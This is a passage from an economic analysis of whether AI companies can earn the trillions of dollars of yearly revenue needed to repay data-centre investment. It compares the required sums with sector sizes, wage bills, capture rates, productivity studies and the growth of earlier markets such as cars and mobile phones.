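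3. Household spending on housing has been growing by about 5% a year, which would take imputed rent to about $2.7 trillion by the middle of 2026.
4. Taking that away from $6.2 trillion leaves $3.5 trillion.

A company selling AI cannot compete for imputed rent, because no one actually pays it. The better measure of the money moving through real estate is therefore $3.5 trillion, which happens to be almost the same as Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.55 trillion.

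The choice of measure also changes which sector is largest. By gross output, American real estate is larger than health care, at $6.2 trillion against $5.3 trillion. By final spending, health care is well ahead of housing services, which the National Association of Home Builders puts at $3.9 trillion a year, including utilities. Without imputed rent, Americans spend only about $1.3 trillion a year on rent and utilities, less than the $1.7 trillion households spend on financial services and insurance.

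Required AI revenue is most like value added, because it counts each customer's dollar once. AI revenue of $6 trillion would be slightly less than the gross output of American real estate, but more than a third larger than its value added. BEA also revises its figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry* listed real estate at $6.21 trillion for the last quarter of 2025, and revisions by September 2026 had lowered that by about $136 billion, more than half of annual AI sales.

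### IT spending includes part of the bill

Gartner expects the world to spend $6.39 trillion on IT in 2026 and $7.35 trillion in 2027 (Gibson, 2026, *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*). The 2026 total includes $879 billion for data-centre systems such as servers, and much of that is the hyperscalers' own capex, which AI revenue has to repay. Without data-centre systems, IT spending in 2026 is $5.5 trillion, a little less than Bain's $6 trillion.

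The overlap is growing. Gartner expects IT spending to rise by $961 billion in 2027, with data-centre systems accounting for about half of the increase. As the industry builds more data centres, total IT spending rises and the required revenue looks smaller by comparison, even if customers are not paying any more.

Gartner's forecasts for AI alone have the same problem on a larger scale. In November, Gartner forecast $4 trillion of worldwide AI spending in 2027. That is more than Van Nieuwerburgh's requirement, but it doesn't mean the industry will be paying its way by next year. Infrastructure makes up $2.4 trillion of it, or 59%, and the rest includes consulting and other services whose revenue may never reach data-centre owners.

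The categories don't match the developers' accounts either. In May, Gartner (2026) forecast that spending on AI models would total $33 billion in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI together sold $27 billion in the third quarter alone, so Gartner must either count most of their sales under another heading, such as software, or have expected far less growth.

Software is a better comparison because customers pay for it by subscription or by use, as they do for AI, and most of the buyers are businesses. Tunguz compares his requirement of $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion with a software market of about $1.4 trillion, so AI would have to become about as large as all of today's software by 2030. To reach $3.55 trillion, it would have to become about two and a half times the size of today's software market.

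### Different years and different countries

Some comparisons are misleading because they set a total for several years against a figure for one year. The bank MUFG points out that AI capex through 2030, which McKinsey projects at $5.2 trillion in its baseline scenario, is larger than the annual GDP of every country except the United States and China. That capex is spread over 2025 to 2030, so it averages about $0.9 trillion a year, less than half the GDP of Brazil, the smallest economy in MUFG's chart.

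The sector table has a milder version of this problem, because most of its figures are for 2023 to 2026, while the larger required sums are for the early 2030s, when the sectors will have grown. American GDP rose 5.4% before adjusting for inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to the BEA. If the world economy grows at 5% a year, $6 trillion in 2031 will be the same share of it as $4.7 trillion in 2026.

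Banks, for example, are likely to stay ahead of AI for longer than the table suggests. The full edition of McKinsey's *Global Banking Annual Review 2026* (Kapoor, Ledbetter et al., 2026) estimates that revenue from clients grew by 6.5% to 7.5% this year, which would take the total to about $6.8 trillion.

The choice between American and world GDP matters most for the $3.55 trillion. That sum is about 11% of American GDP, nearly as much as the 12.3% that goes to housing services, and it is hard to imagine Americans paying all of it. It is a little over 3% of world GDP, which was about $106 trillion in 2023. The world share is the fairer comparison because American AI companies already sell abroad.

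If foreign customers paid half of the $3.55 trillion, they would spend about $1.8 trillion a year on AI that runs in American data centres. That is more than all American exports of services, including tourism, finance and software, which ran at an annual rate of $1.23 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to BEA. The world share also leaves out the data centres that other countries are building, which need revenue from some of the same customers.

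### A hospital that buys AI

Businesses buy most of the AI that Anthropic sells, and they use it to produce something else. The sector table therefore doesn't mean that the world has to make room for a new industry as large as banking. It would have to if people bought all AI in addition to everything else, as they do with chatbot subscriptions at home. A household that subscribes has to cut other spending, save less or earn more to pay for it.

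As an example with invented amounts, suppose a hospital takes in $100 million a year from patients and insurers. It pays $3 million a year for an AI system that writes up doctors' notes and handles insurance forms. The system saves enough staff time for the hospital to cut its payroll by $4 million.

| Hospital's accounts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and insurers pay | $100 million | $100 million |
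| Staff | $60 million | $56 million |
| AI | $0 | $3 million |
| Drugs, equipment and other purchases | $35 million | $35 million |
| Surplus | $5 million | $6 million |

The AI company has gained $3 million of revenue, and health spending is still $100 million. The hospital uses the AI to provide care that patients buy, so their bills already include the price of the AI. The hospital's value added, which is pay plus surplus, falls from $65 million to $62 million, and the other $3 million goes to the AI company and its suppliers. As long as the suppliers are in the same country, GDP stays the same and only the sector in which the money appears changes.

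American hospital care cost $1.6 trillion in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If every hospital spent 3% of its revenue on AI and saved at least that much elsewhere, AI companies would collect about $48 billion a year and the country's health spending would not rise. That is a fifth of what AI companies now earn from all customers.

Whether health spending would stay the same depends on what happens to the savings. Insurers might notice that the hospital's costs have fallen and negotiate lower prices, so health spending would fall while AI revenue rose. Or the hospital might keep all its staff and, where patients are waiting, use the time AI frees to treat more of them, which would raise spending. Recent American experience makes the second outcome quite likely. CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights* attributes the growth in spending in 2023 and 2024 mainly to greater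 demand for care and changes in the kinds of care people received, not to higher prices.

### Why the comparison doesn't set a limit

Because AI is partly an input to other sectors, the size of any single sector doesn't limit how much AI companies can earn. They can sell to hospitals, banks, landlords and software makers at once. Software companies already sell across sectors, and few people think of them as competing with health care for a share of the economy, because health care is one of their customers. Bain's $6 trillion is 94% of bank revenue but under 6% of 2023 world GDP.

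Adding the sectors together would make AI's potential market look much larger than the money available, because it counts some spending twice. A hospital's payments to banks and software companies, for example, are already part of health spending. Final spending or GDP is a safer starting point.

If American households spent as much on AI as they do on petrol and other energy goods, about $415 billion a year, that would supply less than an eighth of the $3.55 trillion. Most of the rest would have to come from businesses, at home or abroad, and a business will pay for AI only if it saves money or brings in more sales. In the hospital example, the AI company was paid out of $4 million of staff time. Workers' pay is therefore a more relevant comparison than the revenue of any sector, and it is many times larger than any of the required sums. The next section considers how much of it AI companies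 could collect.

AI can also look larger beside other sectors partly because it shrinks them. McKinsey's *Banking's AI angst* estimates that AI could reduce banks' profits by about 9% worldwide, with drops of 34% in credit-card lending and 27% in consumer deposits. On 2025 profits of $1.3 trillion, 9% is about $117 billion a year. Dallerup and colleagues expect AI agents to make it easier for customers to do without banks. For example, an agent that moved savings to whichever account paid the most interest would cut banks' margin on deposits. Most of that money would go to savers, and the AI company might receive only a small fee.

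## What buyers could pay

Bain reached its $6 trillion by assuming that capex is a quarter of revenue, without considering who the customers would be. It then looked for customers and estimated an amount for each kind, which Dina reports.

| Source of revenue in 2031 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers, through subscriptions and advertising | $0.2 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| Businesses, for software development, sales, marketing, customer service and IT | $1.0 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
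| Chatbots that carry advertising and replace much of web search | $0.1 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| Self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation | $0.4 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| Physical AI: robots, simulations and digital copies of machines | $0.9 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| Total | $2.6 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| Left over for products that don't exist yet | $3.4 trillion | $2.7 trillion |

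Even if every line reaches the top of its range, about $2.7 trillion of the $6 trillion isn't tied to a named product. Bain suggests AI-driven drug discovery, mental health support and new materials for batteries and chips, but gives no amount for any of them. Only the first two lines are for products people already buy, and together they total five to eight times current AI sales.

Some of the other lines look generous. Advertising appears in both the consumer line and the chatbot line, and most of the money in the chatbot line is already spent on search advertising. If Google's chatbot takes advertisers from Google's own search page, Alphabet gains no extra money for data centres.

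The $900 billion estimate for physical AI is based on the technology cutting manufacturing and research and development costs by 10%. If $900 billion is the total saving, sellers could earn that much only by charging manufacturers everything they save, which would leave manufacturers no reason to buy. If sellers kept 30% of the saving, they would earn $270 billion.

However, the list may not need to reach $6 trillion. On the common assumptions of a 50% margin and a 10% return, Bain's projected spending requires only about $2.6 trillion of sales a year, which is the low total in the table. The named products would then be enough, but only if self-driving vehicles and robots sell as well as Bain hopes within five years.

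Bain also estimates that paying for the build-out would require the world economy to grow about one percentage point faster each year. Over five years, that would add roughly 5% to world output, or about $6 trillion on today's $120 trillion. The required revenue is the same size, so the world could pay it without cutting other spending only if nearly all the extra output went to AI companies.

### Two other forecasts

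The bank Citi has revised its AI forecast several times, and the revisions are easy to misread. Citi's *AI* (2025) forecast that AI revenue would grow from $43 billion in 2025 to $780 billion in 2030. By April 2026, the bank expected the market to reach more than $4.2 trillion by 2030, with $1.9 trillion of it from businesses, according to Reuters' *Citigroup lifts AI market view to over $4 trillion on enterprise adoption* (2026). That looks like a fivefold increase in eight months.

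The two figures probably measure different things. East & Partners' *Rapid AI Adoption Lifts Citigroup Capex and Revenue Forecasts* (2026) reports Citi's March revenue forecast as $3.3 trillion "for 2026 to 2030", alongside a capex forecast of $8.9 trillion that can only be a total for several years. If the $4.2 trillion is also a five-year total, and sales grow at a steady rate from about $200 billion in 2026, annual sales would reach about $1.9 trillion in 2030. That is still more than double the 2025 forecast, and just above the top of Bain's range for existing products. In Citi's March forecasts, five years of revenue is also well under half of the capex, although much of the equipment would keep producing revenue after 2030.

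*US AI is reshaping the composition of enterprise tech spending* (2026), by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, starts from company technology budgets. It forecasts that American businesses will spend more than $1.75 trillion on AI by 2030, up from $230 billion now. That would be 22% of all their technology spending, which implies a total of about $8 trillion, more than Gartner expects the whole world to spend on IT in 2027. Oxford Economics must define technology spending much more broadly than Gartner does. Its AI figure covers the development of AI products as well as their use, and includes roughly $85 billion for IT services, much of which goes to consultants rather than data centres. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to the revenue that could repay data centres.

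### Counting wages instead of software budgets

Anthropic has used a much larger starting point. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company would tell investors its total addressable market, the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible customer, was more than $30 trillion. Dina explains in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (2026) that Anthropic counted the work AI models could do, not what customers spend on software. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, less than a twelfth of Anthropic's figure.

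The $30 trillion is about a quarter of world GDP and far more than Anthropic is expected to earn. In *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate shows how far AI’s funny numbers*, Nolan (2026) interviewed the venture investor Alex Brunicki, who said professional investors would focus more on near-term targets, such as Anthropic's reported goal of nearly $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. That is under 1% of the $30 trillion.

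But wages are a sensible place to start. To turn them into revenue, the calculation needs two more numbers:

AI revenue = wage bill × share of tasks done by AI × share of the saved wage paid to the seller

Suppose a company employs a bookkeeper for $50,000 a year, and AI takes over a fifth of the job. This saves the company $10,000 of work a year. If it pays $2,500 a year for the AI, the seller receives a quarter of the saving.

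The world's wage bill is now about $60 trillion a year. If AI did a fifth of all paid work and sellers received a quarter of the wages saved, as in the bookkeeper's case, AI revenue would be $60 trillion × 20% × 25%, or $3 trillion a year. It is also possible that AI would do 5% of the work and sellers would receive 10% of the savings, in which case revenue would be $0.3 trillion, not much more than now.

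| Share of paid work done by AI | Sellers receive 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.15 trillion | $0.3 trillion | $0.75 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 10% | $0.3 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $3 trillion |
| 20% | $0.6 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $3 trillion | $6 trillion |
| 40% | $1.2 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $6 trillion | $12 trillion |

If sellers receive a quarter of the value of the work AI does, AI would have to do about 24% of the world's paid work to earn Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.55 trillion, and 40% to earn Bain's $6 trillion. To earn Bain's range for business customers, $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, it would have to do 7% to 9%.

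The share of work in this formula has to be weighted by pay. An hour of a lawyer's work in New York counts for far more than an hour of a farm worker's in Malawi. This helps AI companies, because office workers in rich countries earn a large part of the world's wages. But a great deal of paid work is physical. If half of all pay goes to work done at a computer, AI without robots has to do 40% of that work to reach 20% of the total.

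The formula also counts saved time as saved money. A bookkeeper who finishes early may do no extra work, and then the employer gains no money to pay for AI. If many bookkeepers compete with AI for work, their pay may fall, which lowers the most an employer would pay for the software.

Wages do not limit what buyers could pay, however, because AI can also do work that no one was being paid to do. A small firm that could never afford a programmer may pay $200 a month for a program of its own. In Citi's *AI's Mid-Year Review* (2026), Heath Terry, who leads the bank's technology research, argues that a company using AI to cut costs can save no more than its total costs, while a company using it to grow has no such limit. A Bain brief on how AI will change company profits makes a similar distinction. It estimates that $4.7 trillion of yearly profits will be at stake by 2035, with only $1.1 trillion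 coming from productivity gains. Another $2.2 trillion comes from new products and $1.3 trillion from companies taking business from each other. Taking business from a competitor adds nothing to the world's profits, but companies may well pay for AI to avoid losing business themselves.

### How much of the value sellers keep

In the bookkeeper's case, the seller's capture rate (its share of the value it creates) is 25%. The hospital in the earlier example paid $3 million to save $4 million, so the seller's capture rate was 75%. Judging by history, innovators usually end up with much less.

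In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. He compared productivity growth in American businesses with the profits they made from innovation above a normal return on investment. He put innovators' initial share at around 7%, and judged that these extra profits then faded by about 20% a year as rivals copied the innovations and patents ran out. Buyers got the rest, mostly through lower prices.

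If AI did a fifth of the world's paid work and sellers received 2.2% of the wages saved, they would collect only $264 billion a year. That figure is too low, because Nordhaus's 2.2% measures extra profit and the labour calculation should use revenue. A company that sells AI at cost, including a normal return on the money invested, makes no extra profit, but its revenue still pays for electricity, staff and data centres. Data-centre investors could therefore get their 10% even if the AI companies kept almost nothing, provided prices don't fall below the full cost of supplying AI, as they could if the industry builds too much.

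Estimates that do use revenue give capture rates between Nordhaus's 2% and the hospital's 75%. The consultancy McKinsey forecast that AI software and services would have revenue of $1.5 trillion to $4.6 trillion by 2040, and an economic potential of $15.5 trillion to $22.9 trillion a year, according to Marketing AI Institute's *McKinsey*. Dividing revenue by potential gives a capture rate of about 10% at the low end of both ranges and 20% at the high end. Bain, which is more optimistic, expects sellers to collect at least $1 trillion from businesses in 2031 and companies to keep $1.1 trillion of productivity gains in 2035. Sellers would then get nearly as much as their customers, though part of the benefit would go to the customers' own customers.

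The buyer's next-best option holds down the capture rate. If a rival sells an equally good model for half the price, a seller can't charge more than the rival does, however much labour its model saves. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented computers, add to this pressure, and Brunicki expects them to make it harder for Anthropic to win a large share of its market. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue compared prices and usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. Open models performed about 90% as well as closed ones and cost 87% less, but had only about a fifth of the usage. Nagle and Yue estimated that buyers could save roughly $25 billion a year by switching.

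Few buyers had switched, which is good news for sellers, and Terry thinks it will last. Companies adapt a model to their own data and build their systems around it, which makes it expensive to leave. He recalls that investors also expected competition to ruin the profits of cloud companies, which hasn't happened. But $25 billion was a small sum spread over many customers in 2025. Businesses would look harder for savings if they were spending $1.4 trillion a year on AI.

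When a customer moves a dollar from ordinary software to AI, data-centre owners and their suppliers may receive more of it, even if the seller makes less profit. Terry says that about 90 cents of each extra dollar of software sales is profit, compared with 50 cents for AI models, and that the difference goes to the companies that supply the infrastructure.

### Prices fall and spending rises

Token prices show how quickly the value passes to users. Epoch AI (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, found that the price of getting a given score fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. Terry's figure for 2026 is a 90% drop in the cost of generating a raw token about every seven months, which is also about 50-fold a year.

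The average price customers pay has fallen much less, by 88% in the two years to mid-2026, according to Exponential View. If customers had kept buying the same quality of answer, and its price had fallen 50-fold a year, the average would be less than a cent. Instead, they bought better models. Some recent ones cost $125 per million tokens of output, up from $25 earlier, according to Terry. Better models also write more tokens before answering, so a customer can pay more per task even as the price per token falls sharply.

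Total spending has risen even though average prices have fallen sharply. In June 2024 OpenAI was selling at a rate of about $3.4 billion a year, and Anthropic at well under that. Two years later their combined rate was roughly $90 billion a year, more than 20 times as much.

Price cuts alone seem to raise revenue only slightly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud to estimate how much more customers buy when a model gets cheaper. In the short run, usage rose only slightly more than in proportion to the price cut. If a 1% price cut raises usage by 1.1%, for example, halving the price raises spending by about 7%, and an 88% cut raises it by about a quarter, not 20-fold. The effect is probably larger over longer periods, because customers have time to find new uses, but most of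 the growth must have come from more capable models and new users.

That makes the revenue forecasts depend on continued improvement in the models. If the models stopped improving, competition would keep lowering prices, and customers would buy more of the same without spending much more. For now, a shortage of data centres is keeping prices up. Terry estimates that the Western world will add about 15 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026 but needs about 25. He expects output prices to fall as more capacity opens, which is when owners will most need the revenue.

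### What businesses have gained

The shares in the labour calculation are guesses about the future, but several studies measure how much work AI already saves. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official pay records. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI is expected to affect, such as accounting, teaching and software development. AI users saved about 3% of their working time on average. Their pay and hours did not change measurably, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

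If every worker in the world saved 3% of their time, the savings would be worth $1.8 trillion a year. If AI sellers received a quarter of that, they would collect $450 billion, which is nearly double today's sales but far below the required sums. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, though, when most people used AI as a chatbot and agents could not yet carry out long tasks alone.

Studies of particular jobs show larger gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained most. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer, Sonia Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large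 company, which randomly assigned an AI coding assistant to some of 4,867 software developers. Those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks.

AI can help experienced people less, or slow them down. In early 2025 the research organisation METR paid 16 developers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, choosing at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for developers from the original group and 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero. They probably understated the savings, though, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. That reluctance may be more encouraging for sellers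 than the estimated time savings.

Faster work by some employees doesn't always show up in a company's accounts. Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. A gain of that size across the world economy would be worth about $1.7 trillion a year. Bain's range for what business customers will pay is 60% to 80% of that, so either the executives are too cautious or Bain is too optimistic.

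Other surveys have found both better and worse results. In PwC's *29th Global CEO Survey* (2026), which covered 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries, 56% said AI had so far neither raised revenue nor lowered costs, and 12% said it had done both. For *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), the Wharton School surveyed about 800 decision-makers at large American companies, and about three-quarters reported a positive return. Wharton's respondents were responsible for AI at firms big enough to have a budget for it, and were often judging projects they had chosen themselves. A chief executive looking at the whole company may not notice a successful project in one department.

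### The 95% figure

The most quoted finding is that 95% of companies have had no return from generative AI. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally, Chris Pease, Ramesh Raskar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They reported that companies had invested $30 billion to $40 billion, and that only 5% of organisations had put a task-specific tool into regular use with a lasting effect on productivity or profit.

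The 5% figure is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. It is a share of all organisations, including many that never tried such a tool. About 60% had looked into one and 20% had run a pilot, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded, which is not unusual for new business software. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT did much better, and about 40% of organisations put them to use. The researchers looked for results roughly six months after a pilot, which is early for a company that has to reorganise its work. People at four conferences are not a random sample of businesses, and the MIT group develops technology for networks of AI agents, so it had some interest in finding that existing tools fall short.

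Their results also contain evidence that workers value AI. Employees at about 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of the companies had bought subscriptions. This use, which the companies weren't paying for, could become revenue for AI providers.

Citi cites the 95% beside a survey finding that companies earn 3.7 times what they invest in AI. The 3.7 matches the figure in a study that the research firm IDC did for Microsoft, a large seller of AI, and it relies on managers' reports on their own projects. Neither figure is much help in estimating what customers will pay in 2031.

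Businesses' spending is better evidence than what they tell researchers. The twelvefold rise in Anthropic's large customers within a year is hard to reconcile with 95% of projects failing, although some of these buyers are surely still experimenting. Citi's analysts estimated in August 2025 that using AI for customer service, coding and searching for information could save companies about $275 billion a year, assuming efficiency gains of around 30%. AI's customers already pay $235 billion a year. Some of that comes from consumers, but unless businesses are paying AI companies most of what they save, they must be getting more from AI than Citi estimated.

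### What consumers gain and pay

For consumers, the gap between value and payment is wider. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Multiplied by 82 million regular users and 12 months, that made the benefit to consumers about $97 billion in 2024. The main providers took in roughly $7 billion, or about 7% of that. Such answers are imprecise, and a user who can switch to another free chatbot would lose much less than $98 if one provider began to charge.

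The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed more than 5,000 American adults for *2025: The State of Consumer AI* and estimated that only about 3% of the world's AI users had a paid subscription. Reaching Bain's lower figure for consumers, $200 billion a year, would take about 830 million subscribers paying $20 a month. Reaching its upper figure would take almost 1.7 billion. Bain's figures include advertising, so fewer subscribers could be enough. If advertisers provided half of the $200 billion, about 420 million people would still have to pay $20 a month.

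## How fast money has moved into new markets

Bain's required sum is needed in 2031, and the sum for the data centres in Van Nieuwerburgh's model is needed in 2032. A company that will eventually spend $1 million a year on AI may take ten years to reach that level, which would be too late for investors who need the money in five.

### The growth that each sum requires

If sales grow at the same rate every year, that rate is

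yearly growth = (required sales ÷ starting sales)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

Exponential View put sales across the whole market at a yearly rate of $175 billion in June 2026. Bain's $6 trillion is 34.3 times as much. To reach it in five years, by mid-2031, sales would have to grow 103% a year.

| Required sales | By the middle of | Multiple of $175 billion | Growth a year | Time to double | Share of world GDP by then |
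|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | 2031 | 8.6 | 54% | 19 months | 1.0% |
| $3.55 trillion | 2032 | 20.3 | 65% | 17 months | 2.2% |
| $6 trillion | 2031 | 34.3 | 103% | 12 months | 3.9% |

The last column is based on a world economy of $120 trillion that grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. If Bain's projected spending requires only $2.6 trillion of sales, as it does under the common assumptions, the growth rate falls to 72%.

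The required growth rates change little with the later estimate of $235 billion at the end of November as the starting point. Reaching the two smaller sums would then take growth of 50% and 63% a year. Reaching Bain's would still take 103%, because the market seems to have grown at almost exactly that pace between June and November. But the November estimate could easily be $50 billion too high or too low, so the match may be a coincidence.

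AI sales totalled $110 billion in the twelve months to June and were running at $175 billion a year by the end of that period. A forum post summarising the same research, CFA UK's *The State of the AI Economy*, mistakenly gives these figures as revenue for 2025 and 2026, which would be growth of only 59%. The post also reports that sales grew about 35% a quarter for over a year, which compounds to 3.3-fold a year. Bain's path needs 19% a quarter and the $1.5 trillion path needs 11%. Growth could therefore slow a great deal and still be enough to reach any of the three sums, provided that it then held at the slower pace for five or six years.

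### How fast single companies have grown

Very few large companies have kept up growth like this. The research group Epoch AI found only seven American companies in the past fifty years that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly sales within ten years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, and Google took ten. Tesla and Meta therefore grew about 39% a year. Even the smallest of the three sums requires a market that already sells $175 billion a year to grow faster than that.

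AI companies are already breaking the record. Anthropic's sales were below $10 billion in 2025 and about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches October's pace, the 2026 total will be about $53 billion. Even if sales then grow only 11% a year, they will reach $100 billion in 2032, a year less than Tesla and Meta took.

Anthropic gained some of those sales at OpenAI's expense, so You and Bye add the two companies together.

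| Period | Combined yearly rate at the start | At the end | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | more than fourfold |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion | $105 billion | 3.5-fold in about eight months |

Growth normally slows as companies get bigger, but here it sped up for two years. But You and Bye suspect that growth was already slowing during 2026, since the combined rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. They warn against reading much into this because the dates and figures are rough.

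Earlier markets are a better comparison for AI than individual companies are. A market can keep growing through new entrants after its first leaders slow down, but it can also include declining companies that pull the total down.

### Cars, electricity, phones, advertising and the cloud

AI sales of $1.5 trillion in 2031 would be about 1% of world GDP, up from about 0.15% in June 2026. The table shows when five earlier markets passed the same two shares of GDP. American markets are measured against American GDP, and worldwide markets against world GDP. The historical figures are rounded, and defining a market differently could move some of the dates by several years.

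| Market | First sales | Reached 0.15% of GDP | Reached 1% of GDP | Growth a year after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, United States, at wholesale prices | 1896 | 1905 | 1913 | 32% (1905 to 1913) |
| Electricity, United States | 1882 | before 1902 | about 1920 | 10% (1902 to 1922) |
| Mobile phone service, worldwide | 1979 | about 1993 | about 2002 | 27% (1993 to 2002) |
| Internet advertising, United States | 1994 | 2007 | not by 2024, when it was 0.9% | 13% (2007 to 2024) |
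| Cloud infrastructure, worldwide | 2006 | 2020 | not by 2025, when it was about 0.4% | 21% (2020 to 2025) |
| AI, if it reaches $1.5 trillion | 2020 | 2026 | 2031 | 50% (2026 to 2031) |

Cars and mobile phones took eight or nine years to grow from 0.15% to 1%, and AI would have to do it in five. That would be a record, but not an absurd one, particularly as AI reached 0.15% faster than the others. AI took six years from the first sales of OpenAI's GPT-3, or three and a half from the launch of ChatGPT, while cars took nine and the three more recent markets took 13 or 14.

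AI would have to grow faster than electricity or cars did in America to reach either of the two larger sums. Bain's $6 trillion would be 3.9% of world GDP. American electricity bills reached almost 4% of GDP only in the early 1980s, a century after the first power station opened and just after a decade of rising fuel prices. Spending on new cars was still under 3% of American GDP in 1929. Van Nieuwerburgh's $3.55 trillion would be 2.2% of world GDP. American cars reached a similar share around 1920, fifteen years after they passed 0.15%, while AI would have six years to make the same rise.

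Comparing sales in money alone would be misleading, because the economy used to be much smaller. American car makers sold about $400 million of cars in 1913. That is roughly $13 billion in today's money, less than Anthropic sold last quarter, but it was 1% of American GDP at the time. Using American GDP also makes the growth of car sales look faster than it was worldwide. Cars took much longer to reach 1% of the world's GDP, because Americans bought them long before most of the world could.

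Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* describes AI demand as faster than any wave before it, and the CFA UK post puts it at three times the speed of any earlier technology, including the internet. The post gives the example that the industry needed 180 days to add $1 billion of revenue in 2023 and now needs two. Two days is about how long it takes to collect $1 billion at sales of $175 billion a year, so the figures show how large annual sales have become but don't measure how fast they are rising.

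Fast early growth is also a poor guide to later growth. American internet advertising grew 30-fold between 1996 and 2000, from about $270 million to $8.1 billion, or 135% a year. It then fell by a quarter in two years, when the dot-com companies that had bought many of the advertisements ran out of money. It passed its old peak within a few years and kept growing, but a forecast in 2000 that assumed the same growth rate would have been too high by a factor of hundreds within a decade. AI faces some of the same risk, because some of the spending on models comes from startups that depend on investors' money.

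### What holds spending back

Most large organisations decide in the autumn what they will spend the following year. A department that finds a useful AI tool in February may have to wait until the next January for a proper budget. Existing contracts add to the delay. If software contracts last three years on average, about a third of the world's $1.46 trillion of software spending, or roughly $490 billion, comes up for renewal each year. The $1.5 trillion path needs AI sales to rise by an average of $265 billion a year. If all of that came from cancelled software, AI would have to replace more than half of the software up for renewal each year.

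Much of the money therefore has to come from payroll, which takes longer to cut. The hospital in the earlier example pays $3 million a year for AI that eventually saves $4 million a year in staff time. If it dismisses no one but leaves jobs empty as people retire or move on, the savings might build up evenly over two years. It would then save only about $1 million in the first year, leaving it $2 million out of pocket. It would break even in the second year and recover the first year's loss by the end of the fourth. The purchase is a good one, but a hospital short of cash might delay it or try it in one department. Bain's 2025 estimate, which had companies putting their AI savings into new data centres, has the same timing problem, because companies must pay for the AI before they have the savings.

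Staff also have to learn to work differently. Bain's *Technology Report 2026* (2026) argues that growth now depends more on how quickly organisations can absorb AI than on whether they can get it. Gurpiar Sibia, a Bain partner in India, told IANS (*AI boom needs $6 trillion annual revenue by 2031*, 2026) that Indian firms use the same leading models as their competitors abroad, and that the most successful will be those that redesign their work and modernise their data systems quickest. An insurer with claims records in three incompatible databases, for example, has to sort them out before an AI agent can process a claim from start to finish. Bain sells advice on such changes, so it has an interest in this argument, but the Danish workers' time saving of only 3% is consistent with it. IDC (2026) also finds gaps in companies' readiness for AI, and reports that many business leaders admit to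 spending partly out of a fear of missing out. Such spending can come early, but it can also stop suddenly if the results disappoint.

Regulation matters most in markets where Bain expects some of the newer revenue. A drug designed with AI's help still has to go through clinical trials, which usually take years, so one that enters trials in 2027 is unlikely to earn much by 2031. Self-driving vehicles need permission from one government after another. Coding software needs no such permission, which is probably part of why it sold first.

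### What speeds it up

Buyers of earlier technologies had to wait for other things to be built or changed before they could make full use of them. Cars needed paved roads and petrol stations. Factories got little from electricity until their owners rearranged the machines, which often meant waiting for the old steam equipment to wear out. An office worker needs only a browser to start using AI, because customers don't have to build the expensive data centres.

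AI companies also sell through suppliers that businesses already pay. A bank that rents computing from Amazon can add Anthropic's models to the same bill without a new contract or security review. In other cases, software makers find the customers and do the selling. When a customer pays $100 for Cursor, a programming tool, Business Engineer estimates that roughly $60 goes to Anthropic or OpenAI.

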